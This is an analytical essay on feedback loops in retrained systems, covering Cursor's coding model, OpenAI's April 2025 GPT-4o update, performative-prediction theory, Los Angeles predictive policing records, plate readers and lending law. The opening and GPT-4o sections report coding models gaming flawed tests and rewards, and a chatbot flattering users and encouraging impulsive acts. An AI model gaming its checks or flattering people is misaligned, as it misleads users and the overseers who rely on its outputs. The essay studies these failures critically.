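The claim is plausible for broken tool calls, since the logs record the failed call and a user can see that the task wasn't done. The clarifying questions support it less well, because users saw only individual questions, and someone had to track the edit rate across many users to recognise the pattern. The argument also assumes that users object to whatever the hack produces. Jackson and colleagues state a similar assumption when they write that raising the reward leads to a better model if the reward truly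 captures what users want. That condition is in doubt when a policy exploits its reward.

The account comes from Cursor itself and can describe only the hacks the company found. Jackson and colleagues do not say how the company discovered the broken calls, how many checkpoints Cursor released before either fix, or how many users the hacks affected. Those details would show whether Cursor's monitoring keeps up with its training.

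There is better evidence that quick repairs can work when a developer can reliably tell real success from cheating. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) trained coding models on tasks with flawed tests that incorrect programs could pass. When a model exploited a flaw, the method repaired the test during training without penalising the answer that revealed the flaw. Across 20 controlled runs, this reduced reward hacking from 36.9 per cent to 0.06 per cent. On new tasks, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded rose from 21.7 to 46.7 per cent.

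Repairing the tests before training would have missed some flaws, because the policy finds certain exploits only after dozens of updates. This supports treating a hack as a bug report, but the experiments had a ground-truth evaluation for recognising false successes. Cursor's users can't provide such an evaluation for everything the model writes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated ChatGPT much less often than Cursor updates Composer. In the year after launching GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, but one of them still caused trouble within days.

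OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please people. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

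OpenAI finished the rollback less than a week after the first release, which is extremely fast by institutional standards. Correcting the mortgage score took twelve years. But a product this large can affect many people in a few days. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand had acted on bad advice from the new version, that would be half a million people. The proportion is invented, but it shows how a short-lived error can do a lot of harm even without a feedback loop to make it grow.

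The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed the use of memory and newer data. OpenAI thinks each change looked beneficial on its own but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. With ratings weighted at 20 per cent and the main signal at 80 per cent, the candid answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With ratings at 40 per cent and the main signal at 60 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. Training now pushes the policy towards the flattering answer, even though neither signal has changed.

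The favourable tests before release gave little protection against this. The user trials measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Since OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on ratings, good ratings were weak evidence that it had improved. OpenAI researchers were working on related matters, such as emotional reliance, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

OpenAI later said that releasing the update despite some expert testers' doubts was the wrong decision. It said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good, and that it might let volunteers try some updates earlier.

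OpenAI took a weekend to recognise the model's sycophancy in public use, after missing it in testing. Faster testing of the same kind would not have helped. The company needed a test for sycophancy, or more willingness to act on the testers' doubts.

The change was also easier to notice because it was abrupt. Suppose people notice when a new version is at least 10 per cent more flattering than the last one, and each update makes the model 3 per cent more flattering. No single update would attract attention, but after ten the model would be 34 per cent more flattering than at the start. Ten updates would take well over a year at one every two months, or about two days at one every five hours. A developer could catch the drift by also comparing each new version with an old checkpoint, but somebody would still have to measure flattery, or compare the answers and see the extra flattery as a fault.

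### When repeated retraining settles down

If a model changes the data it learns from, repeated retraining might bring it steadily closer to a fixed result, or the model might keep changing. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which it settles. The paper covers prediction in general, including loans where the interest rate affects the chance of default.

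Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. The developer repeatedly finds the parameters with the lowest average error on the data produced by the last model:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises average loss on data from D(θₜ)

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

The constant ε limits how far the distribution of the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure that movement by the earth mover's distance, the least amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss around its lowest point. When γ is larger, the loss rises more steeply away from that point, so the best model moves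 less when the data change.

Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, the best model for the new data moves by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining shrinks the distance to the stable point to at most εβ/γ times its previous value.

If the ratio is 0.8, the distance after ten rounds is at most 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of its initial value. Ten rounds take about two days if there is one every five hours, and ten years if there is one a year.

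A lender's interest rates could have this effect in an extreme case. Suppose that 2 per cent of applicants would default if the lender treated them all as safe, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises the default rate by 0.8 points, through higher interest. The lender first predicts that 20 per cent will default, and 18 per cent do. It retrains and predicts 18 per cent, and then 16.4 per cent default. After ten rounds the prediction is about 11.1 per cent, and it eventually settles at 10. (Here ε is 0.8, and for squared error β and γ are both 2.)

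At that point the lender predicts that 10 per cent will default, and 10 per cent do. The model is perfectly calibrated, so further retraining changes nothing. Yet only 2 per cent would have defaulted if the lender had predicted no risk and charged accordingly. That prediction would also have had a lower average squared error, the lender's own measure, at 0.02 instead of 0.09. Retraining has made the predictions match the outcomes, but it has not removed the harm that the predictions cause.

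Perdomo and colleagues note that a stable model need not be the one with the lowest error on the data it produces. They prove that the distance between the two is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much the loss can change when the data change. The two are therefore close if the model has little influence on the data. In the lending example, L is 1, so the limit is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, which rules out very little. The result also doesn't show that the loss measures the right thing. A model with the lowest possible error in predicting thumbs-up ratings could still be sycophantic.

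If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example that could apply to policing. Suppose a crime will happen unless police patrol, and they patrol only when its forecast probability is at least a half. A forecast of 1 brings a patrol, which prevents the crime, so the next forecast is 0. Police then don't patrol, the crime happens, and the forecast returns to 1. Retraining more often would only make the forecast alternate faster.

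*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) weakens the condition. It proves that retraining becomes stable however the data respond to the model, provided the developer uses a random mixture of all the versions trained so far instead of only the latest one. The proof still requires a loss with a minimum curvature, and it guarantees a stable result but not a good one.

These theorems apply only loosely to iterated RLHF. Large neural networks generally don't have a loss with the required curvature, and policy optimisation is usually too sensitive to the reward model, as Wolf and colleagues noted. So there is no general guarantee that fast retraining will converge. It may still converge, and it worked well in several of the experiments with a correct gold model.

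The distinction between a stable result and a correct one probably carries over to reward models better than the convergence rate does. If a chatbot becomes slightly too agreeable, people who enjoy this keep using it and rate it highly, while some who dislike it stop rating answers or leave. Agreeableness then looks more popular in the next round of data than it did before. If this process settles, it may settle on a chatbot whose remaining users are very satisfied, and more frequent retraining would get it there sooner.

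### When speed helps

Speed is an advantage when an error is easy to see and its effects are easy to reverse. If a coding model makes broken tool calls, the developer can find them in the logs, change how the training treats them and release a better version the same day, and most users lose only a little time. A mortgage lender with an equally obvious fault might need two years to replace its formula.

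Fast retraining does much less to fix errors that users like. GPT-4o's flattery improved some of the measures that OpenAI was watching, so collecting the same feedback more often would have strengthened the wrong signal. Similarly, Wen and colleagues' raters approved wrong answers that looked convincing, and retraining on those approvals more often would not reveal the mistakes they had missed.

Some errors also take time to become visible. Composer usually gets feedback from a user within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the edit contains a security flaw that someone discovers three months later, a model retrained every five hours could have gone through more than 400 checkpoints by then, each trained on feedback from users who thought the code was fine. Restoring an old checkpoint would not remove the flawed code from customers' software.

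Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on coding models to become less frequent but clearer as the models take on longer tasks, because users may return only every few hours and will judge finished work instead of single edits. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible response to flattery, which may please someone today and annoy them in a month, but long-term satisfaction takes time to measure. A developer using this signal can still train every few hours, but it has to wait to learn whether a particular change was an improvement. Until then, it can limit harm by giving the new version to only a small share of its users.

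## What outsiders can see

Cursor's staff noticed that Composer was avoiding edits because they tracked its behaviour across many users. OpenAI's staff recognised GPT-4o's sycophancy from a weekend of usage data and feedback. Outsiders rarely have such data, and to show that a system is doing harm they usually need records held by the organisation running it. In Los Angeles, campaigners and then the city's police inspector general spent nearly two years getting access to such records. Their findings helped to end one policing program and perhaps a second.

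### Two programs in Los Angeles

PredPol forecast where crimes would happen, and by 2019 the Los Angeles Police Department was using it for car theft and for burglary and theft from vehicles. Operation LASER, which the department launched in 2011 to reduce gun and gang violence, targeted people as well as places. Analysts drew "LASER zones" around clusters of gun crime for officers to patrol, and picked out "chronic offenders" in each police area for officers to follow up on. Critics often attacked the two programs together, but evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

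The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) describes how analysts scored people for LASER. Under the rules from 2017, a person got 5 points for gang membership, 5 for being on parole or probation, 5 for each violent-crime arrest in the past two years and 5 for each incident involving a gun. Each "quality police contact" added 1 point. Someone on probation with one recent violent-crime arrest and ten contacts would have 20 points, half of them from the contacts. The 12 people with the most points in each area went on the list.

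Officers then sent some of these people letters, knocked on their doors or checked whether they were keeping to their parole conditions. If such visits counted as contacts, being on the list would help keep a person there. LAPD deputy chief Dennis Kato more or less confirmed this to The Intercept (2018): "If they don't get stopped, they stop being on the list." The loop may have been weaker than that, because department staff told the inspectors that only contacts connected with a gun counted. But none of the documents the inspectors received defined "contact".

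### Getting the records

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition requested the LASER records on 10 May 2017 under California's Public Records Act. It wanted the selection criteria, the databases analysts searched, the police divisions involved and every bulletin the department had issued about a chronic offender. The law gave the department ten days to respond. According to the coalition's *Verified CPRA Petition*, the department took almost four weeks to reply, asked for two more, and later promised the records by 29 July. It had sent nothing when the coalition sued in February 2018. The petition is one side's account, but it attaches the emails.

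The lawsuit produced records much faster than the request had. By early May the group had internal documents from October 2017, which it gave first to The Appeal. They contained the scoring rules and an instruction that analysts keep at least a dozen people under surveillance in each area, so the list would stay full however little violent crime an area had. The department was still withholding records about LASER's funding and data sources.

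The coalition published a critical report that month and pressed the Board of Police Commissioners, the department's civilian oversight body, to act. The board held a special hearing on 24 July 2018, where the coalition, the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California and police commanders spoke. On 14 August it voted unanimously for an audit. Courthouse News' *LAPD Officials Promise Review of Tech-Based Policing Methods* reported that the coalition also wanted the locations of the PredPol and LASER hotspots, and an explanation of how people could contest their place on the list.

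In the same month the LAPD stopped issuing the lists and using the offender database, without announcing it. The public found out only when the inspector general's review appeared the following March. The coalition, which had pushed hardest for the change, kept campaigning for seven months without knowing that it had partly won. Jamie Garcia, one of its organisers, told MuckRock that the suspension was news to her.

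### What the inspectors could measure

The inspectors had much better access than the campaigners. They analysed the LASER database, interviewed staff in eight police areas and downloaded location data from patrol cars. The database listed 637 people, of whom the department counted 234 as active. In the full list, 112 people had no points, apparently because some areas chose people on officers' recommendations instead of the formula. Among the 255 people with itemised scores, 44 per cent had at most one arrest for a violent crime. This evidence was enough to show that the department often didn't follow its own rules.

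It was much harder to tell how the list affected the people on it. About a third of the 2,250 activity entries described arrests, but the inspectors usually couldn't tell whether LASER had led to them or they would have happened anyway. The database also lacked the dates when people joined or left the active list. To test for a feedback loop, one would compare how often officers stopped the same person before and after listing them, but the department hadn't kept the information needed to do this.

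The database didn't record ethnicity either, so the inspectors looked it up. They found that 84 per cent of the active chronic offenders were Latino or Black, against 83 per cent of the people the LAPD had arrested for violent crimes between 2012 and 2018. The list's ethnic makeup was therefore close to that of the department's arrests, but the same police force produced both, so the comparison can't show whether either reflected who committed violent crimes. Lum and Isaac avoided this problem in Oakland by using a health survey as their comparison.

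The LAPD Office of the Inspector General tried to measure how long officers spent in PredPol's forecast areas. The department tracked this time using codes that officers typed in and, separately, satellite tracking of their cars. In the Devonshire area, the codes gave 3,877 hours for 2018 and the satellite tracking gave 901. In Harbor, the codes gave 9 hours and the satellite tracking gave 373. The inspectors decided that the figures were too inconsistent for any closer analysis of PredPol's effect on crime.

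The satellite data did show how briefly officers stayed. In January 2019 they made 24,247 visits to forecast locations, and 74 per cent lasted less than a minute, so officers were probably just driving past. The location with the most visits, 458 in the month, contained a police building. LASER's figures had a similar fault. About half of the hours the department counted as presence in LASER zones came from parked, empty police cars, and three of the zones included police facilities.

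These findings caused problems for both the department and PredPol's critics. The department couldn't show that either program reduced crime. The time officers spent in LASER zones rose by 5 per cent between 2017 and 2018 while violent crime there fell by 5 per cent, but violent crime also fell by 4 per cent outside the zones. A patrol car that passes in thirty seconds doesn't look like the intense policing that the critics described, and the inspectors thought its impact on residents was probably limited. That conclusion rests on a single month in the program's eighth year. About 1,300 visits lasted longer than ten minutes, and the data didn't link them to what officers did there.

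Garcia complained that the review ignored the programs' effects on civil rights. The inspectors did search for complaints and uses of force connected with the chronic offender list, and found one clear case of each. But people could complain about being on the list only if they knew they were on it, and half of the areas the inspectors visited didn't send letters telling them.

### How the programs ended

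The commissioners discussed the review on 9 April 2019. Commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the department wouldn't suspend its location-based tools until someone had evaluated them. The police chief, Michel Moore, replied that dropping PredPol altogether would put officers at a disadvantage, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*. Graduate students from the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that much of the research supporting PredPol came from Jeffrey Brantingham, who co-founded the company.

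The department ended LASER the next day. Its spokesman told reporters that the data were inconsistent and that the department wanted to reassess them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). Moore was more open about public pressure. In ABC7's *LAPD drops program that sought to predict crime amid bias accusations*, he mentioned the criticism and the doubts about fairness when explaining why the chronic offender bulletins would stop. This is fairly good evidence that outside scrutiny helped end LASER.

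PredPol lasted another year. In a memo of 15 April 2020, Moore ended its use immediately, citing the city's financial crisis and the pandemic, which had brought a freeze on new contracts. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition told BuzzFeed News that the real cause was "clearly the community rising up". Six months earlier, his group had organised a letter from 450 academics rejecting the thinking behind PredPol's algorithm.

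Money is a slightly odd explanation, because the inspector general found in 2019 that the LAPD was getting the software free. But The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes Moore on projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars", so the free arrangement may have been ending. The pandemic explains the timing better than the campaign, which had been running for years. The campaign and the review help explain why PredPol was easy to cut, since the department had used it for almost nine years and still had no good evidence that it worked.

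Winning one set of records didn't give the campaigners access to the next. In July 2020 they asked for emails between the police and Brantingham. The department refused to hand them over, and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2021) had to sue again nearly a year later.

### Licence-plate readers in 2026

The same group used the same law against the LAPD's licence-plate cameras, which photograph passing cars so that software can compare each plate with "hot lists" of stolen or wanted vehicles. The case shows how much the city's arrangements for outside scrutiny had improved since PredPol, although the camera system is not a retraining loop and the department doesn't use its data for crime forecasts.

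One of the suppliers, Flock Safety, had 138 cameras on poles around the city. In March 2026, after news coverage of federal agencies' interest in such data, a police commissioner asked the department to report on its relationship with the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD’s relationship with Flock Safety under scrutiny from oversight body* (2026). On 6 May the coalition sued for the contracts. Knock LA's *LAPD Suspends Contract with Flock Safety For Now*, an article sympathetic to the campaign, credits the lawsuit with revealing a three-year agreement that was about to expire.

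In July, the LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) found that the agreement let Flock use the recordings for any purpose. Flock's software could also search plate data from about 1,500 police cars with cameras made by another company, Axon, and the LAPD couldn't produce any written agreement about that access. In 2020, California's state auditor had told the department to put better data safeguards into its contracts, and the inspectors recommended much the same thing in 2026.

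The inspectors also examined alerts from August and September 2025, which came from cameras in police cars. They counted 337 that led to the recovery of a stolen vehicle and 161 in which the camera had read the plate correctly but the vehicle wasn't stolen. Since the plates matched, the fault seems to have been in the hot lists, where some entries stay until somebody removes them. Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* combined the two figures into a 32.3 per cent error rate and blamed Flock, although Flock's cameras were on poles. The rate leaves out every alert with any other outcome, and the department didn't record outcomes fully.

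An audit can also miss a problem because of what the auditors look for. In July 2025, at the inspector general's request, LAPD staff searched the plate systems' logs for the terms "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement) and "immigration", and found neither. Knock LA cites an investigation by the news organisation CalMatters, which found that police in Southern California, including the LAPD, had run searches on behalf of federal agencies and listed "CBP" (Customs and Border Protection) or "HSI" (Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE) as the reason. A search for "ICE" would not have found those entries. The inspectors acknowledge in a footnote that their request covered only ICE.

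The department stopped using Flock in July 2026, when the agreement ran out, and said it wanted clearer terms on privacy and data ownership. The coalition again said that public pressure had forced the decision. Within days, the LAPD was negotiating a new deal, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune. The more lasting result may be the police commissioners' decision, reported in Los Angeles City Council District 13's *What the Flock is going on with Mass Surveillance in LA?* (2026), to require public input and their own vote for any new plate-reader contract. With PredPol, the public debate came years after the department adopted the software.

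Rules of this kind work only if someone enforces them. Dayton, Ohio, required a written policy and a public hearing before its police bought Flock cameras, but a police commander turned on automatic sharing with outside agencies without the safeguards the city had promised. Biometric Update's *LAPD’s withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight* reports that outside agencies then ran about 7,100 immigration-related searches that could have included Dayton's cameras. The city couldn't determine how many had returned a match. An officer who took over the division noticed the problem.

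### Private lenders

Public-records laws apply to government bodies such as police departments, so they would not have helped anyone trying to inspect a bank's scoring model. They don't apply to AI companies either, which makes lending a closer comparison than policing.

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 and its later amendments require most US mortgage lenders to report each application, including the decision and the applicant's income, race, sex and neighbourhood. Regulators publish the data after removing details that might identify people. Anyone can then check whether a lender refuses Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar incomes.

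The public data, however, leave out credit scores and whether borrowers later repaid. Suppose a lender refuses 20 per cent of Black applicants and 10 per cent of white applicants with the same income. The lender can attribute the difference to credit scores, and an outsider can't check this from the published files. Even with the scores, an outsider couldn't tell whether the refused applicants would have repaid. The public data are therefore much more useful for deciding which disparities to investigate than for establishing what is wrong.

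US bank examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's loan files, its scoring models and its own tests of those models, but they generally keep the results confidential. An examiner may therefore get a fault corrected without the public hearing about it, and outsiders have little way to judge whether examiners are doing their job well.

In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, tested the online lender Upstart without either of these. Upstart's model took an applicant's education into account, and the group requested quotes for invented applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. The group needed no data from Upstart, but a handful of invented applicants couldn't show how the model treated real ones.

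Later that year Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending and publish the results. Using Upstart's data, the firm compared approval rates for real applicants and found a substantial gap between Black and white applicants. It could also search for a model that narrowed the gap and still predicted defaults about as well, which no outsider could have done from quotes alone.

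In its final report, in 2024, the monitor said that it and Upstart had failed to agree on whether an alternative model was accurate enough to be a workable replacement. The arrangement gave the public an unusually detailed account of a private scoring model, but the monitor couldn't make Upstart adopt the alternative.

### What AI companies show

Anyone can test a released AI model, much as the advocacy group tested Upstart's. Some companies let people download their models' weights. Companies also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. After an incident, they sometimes explain what went wrong, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

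Outsiders normally can't see the reward model, the preference comparisons used to train it, the versions of the policy between releases, or models that a company uses only internally. Even the fuller accounts, such as those from OpenAI and Cursor, have large gaps. Developers who release a model's weights usually don't release the reward model used to train it, so an outsider can study the finished policy closely and still not know what its developer rewarded.

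Tests of a model's answers work best when the tester knows what to look for. Wang and colleagues exposed invented facts by asking about studies and companies that didn't exist, and anyone could put the same questions to a commercial chatbot. Rare faults are harder to find. If a model gives a certain kind of dangerous answer once in 10,000 replies, a tester needs about 30,000 replies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once. Checking that many is practical when a program can recognise the bad answer, but much less so when an expert has to read every reply.

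Outsiders can also learn little about the cause of a problem from a chatbot's answers alone. A chatbot might invent sources because annotators like confident answers, because the comparisons included few unanswerable questions, or because the developer trained it too long against a slightly flawed reward model. Each cause needs a different fix, so an outsider who sees only the invented sources can report the problem, as outsiders can for a lender using mortgage data, but would have to guess how to correct it.

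Frequent updates make such testing harder still. If a developer replaces its model every five hours, the model would go through nine or ten versions during a two-day test, and the tester could end up with an average over versions that no longer exist. To check for gradual drift, an outsider also needs either an old version that the company has kept available or answers that someone saved from it at the time.

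Some laws and codes now require more disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to a state agency, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The act exempts these incident reports and summaries from the California Public Records Act, which the Los Angeles campaigners relied on, so a group that sued for them would presumably lose.

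The act focuses on catastrophic harm, so a reward model that slowly made a chatbot more flattering would almost certainly fall outside its incident rules. It doesn't require companies to publish reward models or preference data, or to have an outside audit. Companies do have to describe how much they used outside evaluators, which may put some pressure on those that used none.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on evaluation. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to using independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, for models that could pose systemic risks, and to keeping detailed documentation for regulators. Most of this information goes to the EU's AI Office, not the public, so the arrangement is closer to bank examination than to publishing mortgage data.

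### When consent is enough

If an AI company did let an auditor in, the auditor could have much better evidence than the inspectors had in Los Angeles. Those inspectors couldn't establish whether a police car had been in a forecast area, or whether an officer had stopped someone because of the list. Training software can record which version of the policy produced each answer, who or what labelled it, and which reward model was later trained on the resulting comparison. With those logs and the saved checkpoints, an auditor could follow a fault from round to round. The auditor could also rerun part of the training without the suspect data, whereas nobody could rerun a year of LASER.

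A company can grant this access voluntarily, as Upstart did. Its staff are then more likely to explain how the system works, and the auditor doesn't need a court to specify which files to hand over. But the company can decide what the auditor may examine and publish, and when the arrangement ends. The LAPD's search for "ICE" shows how much the scope matters even when nobody refuses to cooperate. An evaluator testing whether a model helps with biological weapons has no particular reason to check whether its reward model rewards flattery.

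A legal right to information matters most when the company expects the findings to hurt it. The LAPD ignored its deadlines for nine months, then released documents within three months of a lawsuit. The California act gives outsiders no comparable right to information about reward models, preference data or models in internal use. An official might get some of this information indirectly, by auditing a company's customers. Illinois's secretary of state checked 12 law enforcement agencies and learned that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to cameras in the state. Biometric Update reports that Flock then paused its federal pilot programs nationwide. A regulator of hospitals or banks could examine their logs of an AI model's answers, although it would see only the answers.

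Outsiders also have to know that a record exists before they can ask for it. The Los Angeles campaigners could request LASER's "pre-determined criteria" because the program had run on federal grants and the US Justice Department had published a description of it in 2012. There may be no public description of an AI company's internal reward signals, so outsiders would depend on employees to mention them. California's act protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the act. An employee who reported that the company gave too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings would probably have to rely on other laws for protection.

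## Who can force a change

Upstart's monitor could inspect the lender's model but couldn't make the company adopt a fairer one. Courts and regulators can sometimes force such a change. To correct a feedback loop, a court generally needs an identifiable person the system injured, a decision traceable to the system, a legal duty that the decision breached, and a remedy that changes the system as well as the individual case.

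People can have a strong case against a practice and still fail to get a court to order a change. In 1976 Los Angeles police stopped Adolph Lyons over a broken tail light, and an officer choked him until he passed out. Lyons sued for damages and asked the court to restrict the department's use of chokeholds. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the US Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that he could seek damages but not the restriction, because he couldn't show that the police were likely to choke him again.

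Regulators have more freedom than private plaintiffs. A state attorney general can usually act for the public without waiting for an injured person to sue, and can negotiate changes to a whole system. But regulators still need to identify a legal duty and have evidence that someone breached it.

### Notices and disputes in lending

When a US lender refuses someone credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires it to give them an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender must give its specific main reasons or explain how to get them. If it relied on a credit report, it must also name the credit bureau that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. The bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete whatever it can't verify.

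The notice gives a loan applicant the decision and the stated reasons for it, which a resident of a heavily patrolled district never gets. If it lists a missed payment on a credit card she never owned, she can have the entry removed and apply again. Such errors are common. In a Federal Trade Commission study of 1,001 consumers (2012), about one in five disputed something that a bureau then changed, and about one in twenty of all participants moved into a better risk tier as a result.

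Disputing a credit report can correct errors in the file, but it can't change the scoring formula. The entries for repaid debts that Classic FICO counted against borrowers were accurate, so borrowers had no errors to dispute. Disputes also can't fix selective labels, because an applicant can't make a bureau record that she would have repaid a loan she never received.

These rights have survived the federal changes of 2025 and 2026, though with less official support. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, published a circular on how lenders should explain refusals that came from complex algorithms. The agency withdrew it on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that it also withdrew guidance on how the companies that supply credit data must investigate disputes.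 *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, confirms that the regulation on adverse action notices has not changed. Lenders must still give specific reasons, but they can no longer rely on the circular for what counts as specific when the decision came from a complex model.

### Disparate impact

Disparate-impact liability is better suited to a faulty formula. It holds a lender responsible for a rule that never mentions race but excludes far more applicants of one race than another, even if nobody intended this. Under the "effects test" that federal regulations applied to credit from 1977, a lender could defend such a rule by showing a legitimate business need. The lender would still lose if another method could reasonably meet that need as well with less disparity.

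Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 42 per cent of Black applicants. Dropping one variable would raise the Black approval rate to 52 per cent and leave the default predictions just as accurate. Under the effects test, the lender would have to give up the variable or find a better reason for keeping it. A regulator could make this case from the lender's overall records, without working out why the lender refused any particular person. The effects test doesn't require intent, so it is especially useful against feedback loops, which can create disparities that nobody intended.

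The federal government has abandoned the effects test for credit. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB proposed a matching rule that November, received about 64,500 comments, and adopted it unchanged in April 2026. Since 21 July 2026 its regulation has stated that ECOA does not provide for an effects test.

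The legal argument over the effects test under ECOA is closer than either side suggests. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB points out that ECOA lacks the kind of language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on in other discrimination laws, and that the old regulation rested solely on legislative history. It also quotes a 1976 Senate report stating that courts were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. NCLC adds that Congress amended the act several times without objecting to the effects test. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the test applies under ECOA.

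The new rule still covers a lender that deliberately uses a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race. It probably wouldn't cover a formula that came to produce the same racial disparity through retraining, because no one chose that result.

Two groups of plaintiffs are trying to overturn the CFPB's revised ECOA rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three others sued in Washington in May 2026. They didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the parties will file arguments until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second suit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed on 29 October. The rule will therefore probably stay in force into 2027.

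Two other routes remain. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, in 2015, and several states have their own credit discrimination laws. But the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

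### Massachusetts and Earnest

A state can already make a lender change its model. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, which used algorithms to decide who got student loans and on what terms (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) describes a three-stage process with "knockout rules", which reject certain applicants automatically. The attorney general alleged that Earnest hadn't done enough to reduce the risk of unfair results for Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

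One disputed variable was the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college. It works rather like a district's crime record in a police forecast. A reliable applicant from a college with a high rate gets a lower score because other students defaulted. If the lender refuses her, it never collects the repayment data that would have lowered the college's rate.

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and change its practices. The agreement took the place of a court order and requires a detailed structure for governing the company's models (DLA Piper, *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models*, 2025). Earnest must also report regularly on its compliance (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC*, 2025).

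The remedy applied to Earnest's lending system, and Massachusetts didn't need each refused applicant to sue. The state also relied on its own consumer protection law, so the later federal rule doesn't prevent similar cases. But because Earnest settled, no court tested the allegations, and the agreement alone doesn't show whether more of the affected applicants got loans afterwards.

### Pasco County

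The most successful American lawsuit over predictive policing concerned a list of "prolific offenders", many of them under 18, that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, picked out with a simple algorithm. Deputies repeatedly visited the people on the list and their families. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) describes deputies looking for reasons to issue citations, such as long grass or missing house numbers. In 2022 the office defended the program, claiming that it connected past offenders with help and had reduced crime (Reason, *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit*, 2024).

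Four residents sued in March 2021, with lawyers from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian legal group. They had unusually good evidence that the visits came from the list, including a body-camera recording in which a deputy told a woman that they were citing her because her son was on it. The case still moved slowly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco* records that the judge dismissed an equal protection claim in March 2022 and that mediation failed a month later.

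The two sides settled in December 2024, just before trial. Under the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (Institute for Justice, 2024), a sheriffs' insurance fund paid the four plaintiffs $105,000 in total. The sheriff declared that he had ended the program and promised not to return to a substantially similar one. The agreement took effect only if the court kept the power to enforce it.

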